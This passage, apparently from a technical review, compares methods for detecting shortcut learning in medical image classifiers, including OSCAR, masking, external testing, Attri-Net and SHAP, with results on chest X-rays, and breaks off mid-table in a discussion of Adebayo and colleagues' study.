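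The tables also reflected a difference in training between two networks. One was trained on action photographs where each action had its own typical setting, such as rock walls for climbing. The other, trained on more varied images, gave more weight to the person in all three actions examined and generally less to the setting.

The table can miss unsuspected shortcuts because it includes only parts that have been named. In the zebra experiment, the researchers themselves put "watermark" on the list of twelve parts. The segmentation model can choose the parts instead, but it may mislabel or miss some. The segmentation also affects comparisons between explanation methods. Six methods largely agreed on which parts of a chihuahua mattered, but Hinns and Martens warn that sharing a segmentation can produce misleading agreement. Agreement between several methods run on one model is therefore weaker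 evidence than it may seem.

The other method, OSCAR, is meant to work even when people cannot see the shortcut. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features involved. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three models: the one under test, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex.

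OSCAR computes maps for all three on the same test images, divides each map into regions and ranks the regions by average attribution. The median rank of each region over all images gives one overall ranking per model. Linear regression then removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict from the other two rankings. The result is the partial correlation

ρ = corr( e_test, e_sex ),

where e_test and e_sex are what remains of the two rankings. A high value means that the model under test differs from the balanced one by favouring regions that help to predict sex.

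Achara and colleagues tested this on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, using heavily skewed training data. In the face data, all but 50 of 10,000 images showed blond women or men who were not blond. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. When the team added images that broke the link, making up as much as 40% of the training set, the correlation fell towards zero on X-rays and became negative on faces, which is a useful check on false alarms. Sex was still almost as easy to predict from the balanced face model's internal features as from the skewed model's, so a test of what the network encodes would not have distinguished the two models.

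The team also reduced the influence of the implicated regions inside the network. On faces, this raised one network's accuracy on its worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%, while using shuffled versions of the map left it at 21.1% on average, so the regions evidently mattered there. On X-rays, the same correction raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% and lowered another's from 34.6% to 33.4%. The maps suggested that these two networks had learned different cues from the same X-rays, one widespread and the other more localised, which again supports inspecting the model that will be used.

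OSCAR still requires a suspected shortcut, labels for it, and enough data to train a balanced model, but the suspicion can be vague. An engineer who thought only that the hospital of origin might matter could train a model to predict the hospital and hope that the tagged corner would stand out. The images must also be roughly aligned, and the results can be no better than the underlying maps.

### How well clustering identifies a shortcut

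Spectral relevance analysis does not require users to name a suspected shortcut in advance, so its reliability matters more for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender used it to identify which training images contained an unwanted feature. Their results were mostly disappointing, but this is unlikely to reflect bias against the method, since they work in the same Berlin research group as one of its inventors. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with as few as ten in the groups that did not follow the usual link between feature and label.

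| Unwanted feature | Correct labels, from worst group to best |
|---|---|
| Brightness behind a coloured square | 82% to 100% |
| Opacity of a watermark on faces | 20% to 99% in one version, no usable labels in the other |
| Colour cast from the hospital, on tissue slides | 65% to nearly 100% in one version, partial labels in the other |
| Size of an ovarian follicle | 63% to 97% |
| Gender, when the task is hair colour | no usable labels |

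The 20% figure is for unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. There were ten of these. The analysis put 30 images in that group, and six of them belonged there. Labelling every image correctly is harder than exposing a shortcut, and a person might still notice the watermark in such a group.

The method's need for human help is a more serious problem for exposing spurious correlations. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, knowing which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their results, and even with it, they did not succeed for gender.

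Some of the failures are more encouraging, because the analysis picked up features that the experimenters had not intended to test. On the tissue slides, it grouped images by a black bar that partly covered a few of them, and on the hair-colour photographs it grouped them by background colour. The bar appeared only on images of healthy tissue, so it could have been a shortcut that nobody suspected. The experimenters had no labels for the bar and did not investigate it further, so we don't know whether the network relied on it.

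## The case that only an intervention shows reliance

Delzer and Bender found a black bar on the tissue slides that the network might have used, but they did not establish whether it did. That would require a flip test. On a third view, every explanation, whether built in or added afterwards, supplies only a hypothesis about what a model relies on, and confirming it requires changing the data or the model.

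If that is right, the choice between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc methods matters less than whether a test follows. Suppose one engineer finds a tagged corner among a prototype network's stored examples, and another sees the same corner highlighted on an attribution map. Both should run the flip test. Because they can run this test, missing a spurious feature is much worse than raising a false alarm. The test will show when the model doesn't rely on a flagged feature, but engineers won't test a feature they don't suspect.

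The flip test works for a tag because people can paste one in or cut one out. It is harder to apply to a patient's age, or to a feature that nobody has identified. Researchers have developed other interventions for these cases.

### Masking the relevant region

Masking requires the experimenter to know only which part of the image should matter. If a model can still detect lung disease when the lungs are blacked out, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks on five versions of the images: the full image, the image without the lungs, the lungs alone, and versions of the last two that used a rectangular box instead of the lungs' exact outline. The box is useful because a black area in the exact shape of the lungs still reveals that shape.

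With the lungs boxed out of both the training and test images, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia.

Some signs of disease lie outside the lungs, so the team asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read a sample of the masked images. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which the exact outline leaves visible. The test used only one doctor and a small sample, but it suggests the networks were mostly not using signs that doctors would recognise.

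However, a network trained on images without lungs can learn only from the rest of the image. Its success shows that the collection contains spurious correlations, but not that a network trained on full images would rely on them. To test reliance, the team applied the networks trained on full images to the masked images. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone, where the AUC for effusion and pneumonia was near chance or below it. This is much better evidence of reliance, although the mask itself may explain part of the drop, since the training images included nothing like a pair of lungs on a black background.

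Masking can also miss a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues also studied glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose by comparing the optic disc at the back of the eye with the cup at its centre. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when the mask was a box, against 0.68 on full images and 0.78 on the disc alone. A model without a shortcut would produce this pattern. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the networks trained on discs rose to 1.0. Disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, so these networks probably had a shortcut inside the region that the masks treated as relevant. SHAP also highlighted the disc, but that can't show whether a network is using the disc's size or its cup.

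### Testing at other hospitals

A model that relies on one hospital's tags should do worse at a hospital without them. In 2020 many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to test whether the results would hold elsewhere. In their first dataset, the positive images came from scientific publications and websites and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. In their second dataset, all the images came from one region of Spain.

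Each network had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from its own dataset, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on images from the other dataset. Chance is 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance. The drop alone doesn't prove that they used shortcuts, because X-rays chosen for publication may show more obvious disease. To test that explanation, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

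The drop also did not identify the features responsible. To find them, the team turned to attribution maps, which often highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the image and the shoulders. They then edited some images to test these suspects. As a control, they made the same kind of edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and fewer than 1% of these had a larger effect. The table gives the log odds of COVID-19 that DeGrave and colleagues report for three edited images, with the probabilities they imply:

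| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | one in a million → just under 50% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | over 99.9% → 99% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | one in 76,000 → 0.8% |

The marker has a very large effect on the first image, but none of the three edits pushes the prediction past 50%, so a flip test with that cut-off would have recorded no flips. Measuring how far the output moves is therefore more sensitive than counting flips, particularly when a model is very confident or has several shortcuts that support one another.

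External tests can also distinguish a good dataset from a bad one. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx, a public collection, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. The first model's AUC fell from 1.00 on its own test images to between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. The second model's AUC was 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the outside ones. As with the tag rule, the model that scored higher on its own test images did worse on outside data.

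To find out what was wrong with COVIDx, Zhang and colleagues trained "detective" models. They split 46,894 normal X-rays at random into two halves and altered the sharpness of one half, so a network that learned to tell the halves apart could only be using sharpness. Applied to COVIDx, this network separated the COVID-19 cases from the rest with an AUC of 0.84, and a similar detective for contrast reached 0.81. Both scored close to 0.5 on the three outside collections. This method tests the data, so it doesn't prove that the COVIDx model used sharpness or contrast. But it can check for features that fill the whole image, where an attribution map has no particular region to highlight.

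The main weakness of external tests is that the outside data may contain the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well in both of their datasets, and that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in the two datasets. Some of the performance that carried over to the external data may therefore have been spurious too. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance.

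A low score on outside data can be just as hard to interpret. When Sourget and colleagues tested their effusion networks on American X-rays, the networks trained on the lungs alone had an AUC of 0.53, slightly below the 0.58 of those trained with the lungs covered by boxes. Anyone who judged by these scores would have concluded that the lungs were the shortcut, which is implausible.

### Varying what the model encodes

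Age poses a different problem. Many diseases become more common with age, so a model may be right to use it to some extent, and nobody can simply cut it out of an X-ray. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, change the model instead. They count age as a shortcut if using it makes the model's errors depend on age without considerably improving its performance, which is a narrower definition than the usual one. The test works as follows:

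1. Add a second output to the disease network that predicts the patient's age. During training, update the shared part of the network in the direction −(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age), where each L is a prediction error and ∇ is its gradient. A positive λ strengthens the information about age in the network, and a negative λ weakens it.
2. Freeze the shared part and fit a linear model that predicts age from it. The average error in years shows how strongly the network encodes age. A large error means weak encoding.
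3. Fit one curve for how the true positive rate changes with age and another for the false positive rate. The average steepness of the two, s, measures unfairness. An s of 0.01 means that performance changes by a factor of about e^(0.01 × 10) ≈ 1.105, or 10.5%, per decade of age.
4. Repeat for many values of λ, and calculate the rank correlation between the age error and s. If it is clearly negative, weakening the age information made the model fairer, which indicates a shortcut.

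For effusion, Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks on each of three versions of an X-ray collection: the original, one with a larger age gap between sick and healthy people, and one with almost no age gap. They also applied the test to a model that recognises acne in photographs of skin.

| Task and training data | Age gap | Correlation | Shortcut detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3 years | −0.224 | yes |
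| Effusion, gap enlarged | 11 years | −0.668 | yes |
| Effusion, balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | no |
| Acne | 19 years | −0.177 | no |

The effusion results are a good check on the method, because the correlation strengthened when the team enlarged the gap and disappeared when they removed it. The acne result is more surprising, because varying the age information did not reliably change the unfairness. Age was strongly linked to the label, the network encoded it strongly, and the model was much worse at detecting acne in older patients, all of which suggested a shortcut. The result does not prove that there was no shortcut, though, as the correlation was close to statistical significance (p = 0.07).

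As with sex in the OSCAR experiments, finding that a network encodes age is weak evidence that it relies on age. Among effusion networks that encoded age about equally strongly, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on data with the enlarged gap.

This matters for the many methods that look only for encoded information. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 13 detection methods on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to represent each image. Three methods flagged a shortcut in every artificial dataset that contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to flag a shortcut removed these false alarms but also missed the weakest planted signals. On real chest X-rays, simple linear classifiers detected sex in most of the networks but never detected race, which several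 other methods flagged. Cajas and colleagues warn that detecting an attribute in an embedding doesn't imply that the model relies on it. Their methods would presumably also flag Brown and colleagues' balanced networks, although those were almost perfectly fair.

Shortcut testing needs age labels and many rounds of training, and it assesses a way of training models rather than one finished model. A hospital could not apply it to a classifier whose vendor keeps the training data and the network private.

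### Replies from the other two camps

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that most interventions test a feature someone already suspects, and that explanations are a good way to find such features. The flip test, the detectives and shortcut testing all require a suspected feature. Masking and external tests don't, but they show only that something is wrong. DeGrave and colleagues needed attribution maps to trace a drop in performance to the markers and shoulders, and they conclude from their experiments that developers should use explanation methods before any clinical deployment.

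However, explanations do not always identify a recognizable feature to test. In *Mask of Truth*, SHAP highlighted a pacemaker as a reason for predicting an enlarged heart, which is easy to understand and test. But on images without lungs, it highlighted areas at the edge where Sourget and colleagues could see no reason for the prediction. An engineer could mask those areas but would still not know what the network had detected there.

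Defenders of interpretable models reply, more fundamentally, that a fully readable model makes the experiment unnecessary. In the additive pneumonia model, anyone can calculate how the prediction would change if a patient's asthma entry changed from "yes" to "no" by reading the asthma term and any pair terms that include it. The explanation is then more than a hypothesis, because it already contains the result of the flip test for every patient.

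This reply is convincing for small models on tabular data, but it doesn't extend to most image models. For example, the mask in an AIM network doesn't rule out that the background has an influence, so someone still has to change the water in the image to find out whether it affects the prediction.

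## The direct comparison on chest X-rays

For most image models, we can't tell from definitions which kind of explanation exposes a shortcut better. One way to test this is to plant a shortcut in a set of images, train both kinds of model on them, and compare their explanations.

In 2023, Sun and colleagues used chest X-rays to compare how well inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations expose spurious correlations. Many post-hoc methods had previously detected a spurious background in pictures of birds and dogs, but Adebayo and colleagues had found them ineffective on X-rays of hands and knees. In the chest X-ray comparison, an inherently interpretable model did best overall, and SHAP, a post-hoc method, was also among the top performers.

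### Three planted shortcuts

The task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Sun and colleagues added one of three artefacts to the images, each modelled on something that occurs in real X-rays:

- a hospital tag in the lower left corner
- bright vertical lines, like those that foreign material in the machine's light path can cause
- a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image, which they had noticed in many CheXpert images

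The artefact appeared on 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images, depending on the training set, and never on the negative ones. The test images had the same share, so a model could raise its test score by using the artefact. If p is the share of positives with the artefact, a classifier that used only the artefact would have an AUC of (1 + p)/2, because it would rank every marked positive above every negative but could not separate the other positives from the negatives. Its AUC would be 0.6 at 20% contamination and 1 at 100%.

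The team trained Attri-Net and a standard convolutional network, ResNet50, as classifiers. Their AUCs were similar, rose with contamination and came close to 1 when every positive had the artefact. The team then explained ResNet50's predictions with five post-hoc methods: LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation (a kind of gradient map) and Gifsplanation, which exaggerates the features behind a prediction and shows how the image changes. For Attri-Net, the model's own maps served as the explanation.

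### Two scores for an explanation

Confounder sensitivity is the share of the artefact's pixels that fall within the top 10% of pixels on the attribution map. Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels and the tag covers 200 of them. If 150 of the tag's pixels are among the top 1,000, the score is 150/200 = 0.75. A random ranking of pixels would score about 0.1.

The other 850 highlighted pixels don't affect the score, which is reasonable because a model may use the heart as well as the tag. But this means a map can score a perfect 1 with 80% of its highlighted pixels outside the tag, and a person might not notice the tag on such a map. The maximum possible score is also lower for large artefacts. If an obstruction covered 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels, no map could score above 0.5.

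The second score, explanation NCC (normalised cross-correlation), compares the explanations of one image with and without the artefact. It is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and near 0 if they are unrelated. When an artefact flips the prediction, the explanation should change too, so a lower score is better. But the score doesn't measure where the map changed. In *Attri-Net*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) mention the criticism that explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP vary strongly from one run to the next, so a low correlation could be partly due to noise.

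Both scores use only images whose prediction flipped, at most 100 each time. This is the best feature of the design, because the model's reliance on the artefact is certain in every image that counts. It does cause two oddities:

- At 0% contamination the ideal confounder sensitivity is supposed to be 0. But if adding a tag flips a prediction, the tag did influence the model on that image, even though the model never saw tags in training. A map that marked the tag there would not be a false alarm.
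- At 100% contamination some results are missing because no prediction flipped. One would expect the opposite, since a model that relied on the tag alone should flip every time. The outputs may have moved a long way without crossing the threshold, as in the COVID-19 edits by DeGrave and colleagues, but the paper doesn't explain it.

### How Attri-Net reaches a prediction

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, introduced the design. It works as follows:

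1. A generator network takes an X-ray x and a disease c and produces a map M_c(x). The map gives, for every pixel, the change that would make the image look free of the disease.
2. Adding the map to the X-ray gives an altered image, x̂ = x + M_c(x). During training, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell altered images from real images without the disease, while the generator learns to fool it.
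3. Average pooling shrinks the map by replacing each block of 32 × 32 pixels with a single number. For the 320 × 320 images in the 2024 paper, this leaves a grid of 10 × 10 cells.
4. A logistic regression multiplies each cell by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(disease c | x) = σ( Σ_ij w_ij · S(M_c(x))_ij ).

Here S is the pooling step, w_ij is the weight of the cell in row i and column j, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The idea is that a sick patient's image needs large changes to look healthy, while a healthy patient's needs almost none, so the map itself contains the diagnosis.

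Two more training terms shape the maps. One penalises large changes, twice as heavily for healthy images as for sick ones. The other pulls each patient's map towards the average for their class, sick or healthy, called the class centre.

Suppose the cell over the tag has a value of −0.1, because the generator darkens the bright letters, and a weight of −20. The cell then adds 2 to the log odds. If all the other cells together add −0.5, the total is 1.5 and the predicted probability is 82%. Without the tag cell, the total would be −0.5 and the probability 38%, so a reader can see that the tag cell made the difference.

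### What stays opaque

That last calculation gives the effect of deleting one cell from the sum. It is not a flip test, because removing the tag from the X-ray would make the generator compute a whole new map. Unlike the additive pneumonia model, Attri-Net is readable only in its last hundred or so weights per disease. The generator that feeds them is a deep network, with six residual blocks between the layers that shrink the image and the layers that enlarge it again, and nobody can read off why it changed a given pixel.

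The generator also learns from the classification error, which pushes it to produce maps that the logistic regression can separate easily. In principle, it could detect the tag in the corner and encode its presence elsewhere on the map, which would mislead the user.

Experiments by the designers show that the readable last step does not by itself make the maps informative. They trained versions of Attri-Net with some of the training terms left out and measured class sensitivity. For this score they put the maps of one patient with a disease and three without it into a 2 × 2 grid, and computed the share of the total attribution that fell on the sick patient. A perfect score is 1, and 0.25 means that the sick patient's map has no more weight than the others. The table gives AUC first and class sensitivity second, for two collections of chest X-rays:

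| Training terms | VinDr-CXR (2023 paper) | ChestX-ray8 (2024 paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.934 / 0.252 | 0.756 / 0.436 |
| Plus realistic altered images | 0.944 / 0.160 | 0.765 / 0.665 |
| Plus penalty on large changes | 0.940 / 0.526 | 0.778 / 0.954 |
| Plus class centres | 0.941 / 0.551 | 0.779 / 0.951 |

Every version classifies by applying logistic regression to its own map, so all are inherently interpretable in the same sense. Yet on VinDr-CXR, the first version separates sick from healthy patients about as well as the last, even though its maps have almost the same total weight for both groups. The classifier evidently used some pattern in those maps, but a user comparing their brightness would have learned nothing about which patients were sick. The additional training terms made the later maps useful.

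### Results by artefact

In the planted-shortcut experiment, Attri-Net and SHAP came closest to the ideal on both scores. SHAP did extremely well on the hospital tags but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's use of superpixels, which are patches of the image that each receive a single value. A tag is small, so one patch is likely to cover all of it.

A made-up example shows why lines are harder than tags. Suppose an image of 100 × 100 pixels is divided into 25 square patches of 400 pixels each. If the tag lies inside one patch and that patch ranks first, the tag scores 1. A thin line from top to bottom crosses five patches, or 2,000 pixels, but the top 10% includes only 1,000. Even if SHAP ranked those five patches above all others, the line could score no more than about 0.5. Some of SHAP's trouble with lines may therefore come from coarse patches rather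 than a failure to detect the line. That would not make its explanations more useful, though. In the example images with lines, only Attri-Net highlighted them in a way people could understand.

The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the artefact, so a highlighted tag on one of its maps is not evidence that the model learned a shortcut.

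Attri-Net had the most balanced results across the three artefacts. But for a practitioner, the gap between SHAP and Guided Backpropagation matters as much as the gap between SHAP and Attri-Net, because choosing the wrong post-hoc method would have led to poor results.

Sun and colleagues conclude that people who need to check an existing black box should prefer SHAP, and that Attri-Net's performance is evidence for Rudin's view that interpretable models are the better choice. Both conclusions seem fair within limits. But they also claim in their abstract that the two techniques can "reliably identify faulty model behavior", which is hard to reconcile with SHAP's results on the lines.

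### Does the result extend to other interpretable models?

The comparison includes one inherently interpretable model, Attri-Net, which is unusual. I think the most important reason for caution is how it learns its maps. No negative training image had a tag, so the discriminator could easily identify an altered image as fake if it still had one. Training therefore strongly favoured erasing tags. This pressure comes from the data and would exist even if the classifier ignored the tag. The 2024 paper makes a similar point in the model's favour, saying that Attri-Net is useful for detecting bias in datasets because it is trained to capture everything related to a diagnosis.

 

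Prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are trained without such an incentive, so we can infer little about them from Attri-Net's success. That success may be due as much to the training against a discriminator as to the readable last step.

The same mechanism could cause false alarms. A map could mark the tag because tags are common among sick patients, even if the logistic regression gave that cell a weight near zero. The 2024 version of Attri-Net addresses this by multiplying the map by the weights before showing it to the user. The direct comparison didn't test for this problem, because its only control was a training set with no artefacts. A better control would be a model that was trained on tagged images but didn't rely on the tags.

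Later work on post-hoc methods suggests that this control matters. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports an experiment with pictures of a microscope lens and a timestamp inserted into skin images at controlled rates. The network learned to use the lens as a sign of melanoma, and relied on it more at higher rates. Probes and concept activation vectors, two common ways of testing for concepts inside a network, flagged artefacts that the network had never learned, while the paper's new method gave those artefacts near-zero importance. The experiment as described concerns methods applied to a trained network, so we can't tell from it how Attri-Net would have done.

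The three researchers who ran the comparison had also helped to design Attri-Net. They used default settings for every method, which may have favoured Attri-Net because it was developed on chest X-rays, including CheXpert, while most of the post-hoc methods came from work on ordinary photographs. They had planned to include a second inherently interpretable model, CoDA-Nets, but dropped it because it needed lengthy tuning for each type of experiment. That is understandable with three artefacts and five levels of contamination, but leaving out models that are hard to train makes inherently interpretable models look better as a group.

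It is also difficult to separate the explanations from the classifiers. When an artefact was present, SHAP tended to highlight only the artefact, while Attri-Net also highlighted features of the enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 and Attri-Net may have made their decisions differently. If so, both explanations could be right, but SHAP may instead have missed ResNet50's use of the heart. Each classifier also has its own flipped predictions, so the two methods may have been tested on different images. Running SHAP on Attri-Net as well would have helped, because both explanations would then have described the same model.

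Finally, all three artefacts were visible and had known outlines, which the confounder sensitivity score requires. Many real shortcuts lack these properties, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* points out that most analyses of attribution maps assume people can see the cue. Attri-Net might spread an invisible cue, such as one to the patient's sex, thinly over the whole map, and nobody knows whether a user would recognise it. Sun and colleagues also did not ask anyone to look for the artefacts. They call experiments with people the ultimate test of an explanation and leave them to future work.

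### A tag in the global explanation

In the 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues also put the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the cardiomegaly images in CheXpert and trained Attri-Net on them. They then examined the class centre for cardiomegaly, which is the average map of the sick patients, rather than individual images. The text was clearly legible in it. The confounder sensitivity was 0.747, meaning that about three quarters of the text's pixels were among the top 10%.

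This is an advantage for someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut. One picture summarises the whole class, so she doesn't have to open the right X-ray or think of tags beforehand. The corresponding picture for edema, or fluid in the lungs, also showed faint traces of the text, although the team had added the tag based only on cardiomegaly. They took this as a sign that the two conditions tend to occur together and that the model was using the tag for edema too.

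However, the class centre has limits as a detector. It is an average, so a tag on 1% of the sick patients would appear about one fiftieth as strongly as a tag on half of them, and a tag whose position varied would blur. The 0.747 comes from the class centre alone, without the weights of the logistic regression, so it shows what the generator tends to erase, not how much the classifier relies on it. The faint text for edema might mean only that patients with edema had more tags. A flip test on the edema prediction could have shown whether the classifier relied on them.

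The team also tried to remove the shortcut. They retrained the model with a penalty equal to the share of the map that fell outside a mask over the centre of the image:

L = 1 − ( Σ G·|M| ) / ( Σ |M| ),

where G is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and both sums run over all pixels. The confounder sensitivity fell to 0.002, and the text disappeared from the class centre. Sun and colleagues conclude that the new model depended less on the tag, which is plausible, as the classifier can no longer use the corner of the map directly. But the penalty punishes the model for showing the tag, and the generator still receives the whole X-ray, tag included. It could in theory pass the information on through the centre of the map. The paper supports its conclusion with the new maps and reports no flip test, so we can't rule out that the training partly hid the shortcut instead of removing it.

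Sun and colleagues ran this experiment only on Attri-Net, with no post-hoc methods for comparison, because none of the other methods they had assessed could produce a global explanation. But one could average SHAP maps over many patients, or group maps as spectral relevance analysis does, and it would have been useful to see whether "CXR-ROOM1" was legible in those too.

### B-cos networks against SHAP

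The same paper does compare more methods on ordinary X-rays without planted artefacts, and it includes a second inherently interpretable model. B-cos networks are a more general successor to CoDA-Nets, the design that the 2023 comparison dropped. They express each prediction as a weighted sum of the input pixels,

score = Σ_i W_i(x) · x_i,

so pixel i contributes exactly W_i(x) · x_i. The sum is exact, but the network computes a new set of weights for every image. Removing a tag would therefore change the weights on the lungs as well, and a user cannot predict the effect by crossing out the tag's terms. *Faithful* in the title of *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), a later application of the design, has to be understood with this in mind.

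The table lists class sensitivity, then disease sensitivity, which is the share of the attribution that falls inside the region where experts marked the disease.

| Explanation | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attri-Net | 0.684 / 0.207 | 0.951 / 0.158 | 0.862 / 0.075 |
| B-cos network | 0.266 / 0.259 | 0.276 / 0.235 | 0.240 / 0.089 |
| SHAP | 0.351 / 0.219 | 0.434 / 0.278 | 0.306 / 0.067 |
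| Gifsplanation | 0.300 / 0.191 | 0.688 / 0.178 | 0.317 / 0.052 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.303 / 0.175 | 0.263 / 0.176 | 0.267 / 0.047 |

The B-cos network scored lower than SHAP for class sensitivity on all three datasets, and its scores stayed close to 0.25, the score for maps that don't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. Sun and colleagues also found its maps noisy and hard to interpret. CoDA-Nets had done somewhat better in the first Attri-Net paper, where they scored below SHAP on CheXpert (0.358 against 0.475), level with it on ChestX-ray8 and above it on VinDr-CXR. So an inherently interpretable model's maps are not necessarily easier to use than SHAP's.

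These scores measure the quality of explanations, not the detection of shortcuts. Suppose a model follows the tag rule and a map marks only the tag. If the sick patient in each grid has a tag and the healthy ones don't, the map gets a perfect class sensitivity of 1. Its disease sensitivity is 0 because the tag lies outside the heart, even though an engineer looking for shortcuts would want to see exactly this map. Faults in the model lower disease sensitivity just as faults in the explanation do.

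Class sensitivity also favours Attri-Net for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. Its training penalises changes to healthy images twice as heavily as changes to diseased ones. This pushes the maps of healthy patients towards blankness, which raises the score. On disease sensitivity, where it has no such advantage, Attri-Net trailed SHAP on two of the three collections until its training included the experts' markings.

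The paper gives firmer support to Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. Attri-Net's AUC was 0.873 on CheXpert, 0.779 on ChestX-ray8 and 0.789 on VinDr-CXR, while ResNet50's was 0.875, 0.778 and 0.764. The B-cos network scored slightly lower on the first two datasets and much higher on the third, at 0.836.

### Comparisons since then

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested both families on their ability to expose shortcuts in chest X-rays, although one could easily be missed in a literature as scattered as Delzer and Bender describe. Recent work has tended to develop one family at a time. For example, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) extends OSCAR, which compares three models' attribution maps.

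OSCAR averages over a whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. The new method keeps a separate result for each image. It divides the image into a grid, computes which cells support the shortcut and which support the task, and groups images with similar patterns. In tests on CheXpert and four other datasets, with two kinds of network, it found several distinct patterns within a single dataset, with different error rates. Covering or suppressing the regions that supported the task made the models considerably worse, which is some evidence that the maps identified regions the models used.

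Achara and colleagues did not test an inherently interpretable model. They argue that prototype and concept models are less useful for auditing a fixed, trained model when the relevant cues are unknown and may vary between images. That is clearly right for an engineer checking a vendor's classifier, but it doesn't help a developer who can still choose which kind of model to build. The 2023 experiment is still the closest to a direct answer for that developer on chest X-rays, though it included only one interpretable model.

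## Whether post-hoc explanations find a shortcut nobody suspected

The chest X-ray comparison scored every map against the known outline of a planted artefact. An engineer who receives a finished model has no such outline and may not even suspect a problem. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study for this situation. In their example, an engineer has to assess a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can confirm a visible shortcut the engineer already suspects, but are ineffective for finding an unsuspected one.

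That conclusion has held up fairly well, though partly for reasons other than the ones they gave.

### Planting a tag, stripes or a blur

The team trained networks on hand X-rays to place children in one of five growth stages, on knee X-rays to grade arthritis from 0 to 4, and on photographs to tell ten dog breeds apart. In some training sets, they planted a signal in one class only: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, that class was the pre-puberty stage.

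They then sorted the networks with the flip test, classing those above 85% as defective and those below 10% as healthy. Networks that rely moderately on a signal fall between these thresholds, so they compared only clear cases.

The team explained these networks with attribution maps, TCAV's concept tests and rankings of training examples. They used four kinds of attribution map: the plain gradient map; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from black; and Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.

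### Scoring the maps

Adebayo and colleagues judge the maps with three measures:

- **Known shortcut.** Give a defective model a tagged image and compare its map with an ideal map on which only the tag is lit. A high score is good.
- **Unsuspected shortcut.** Give the same untagged image to a defective model and a healthy one, and compare their maps. If the maps look alike, the engineer has nothing to warn her, so a high score is bad.
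- **False alarm.** Give the same tagged image to both models and compare their maps. A high score is bad here too. A variant compares the healthy model's map with the ideal map for a defective one.

Each comparison uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. The team reads 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Unrelated natural images score below 0.005. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

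| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unsuspected shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
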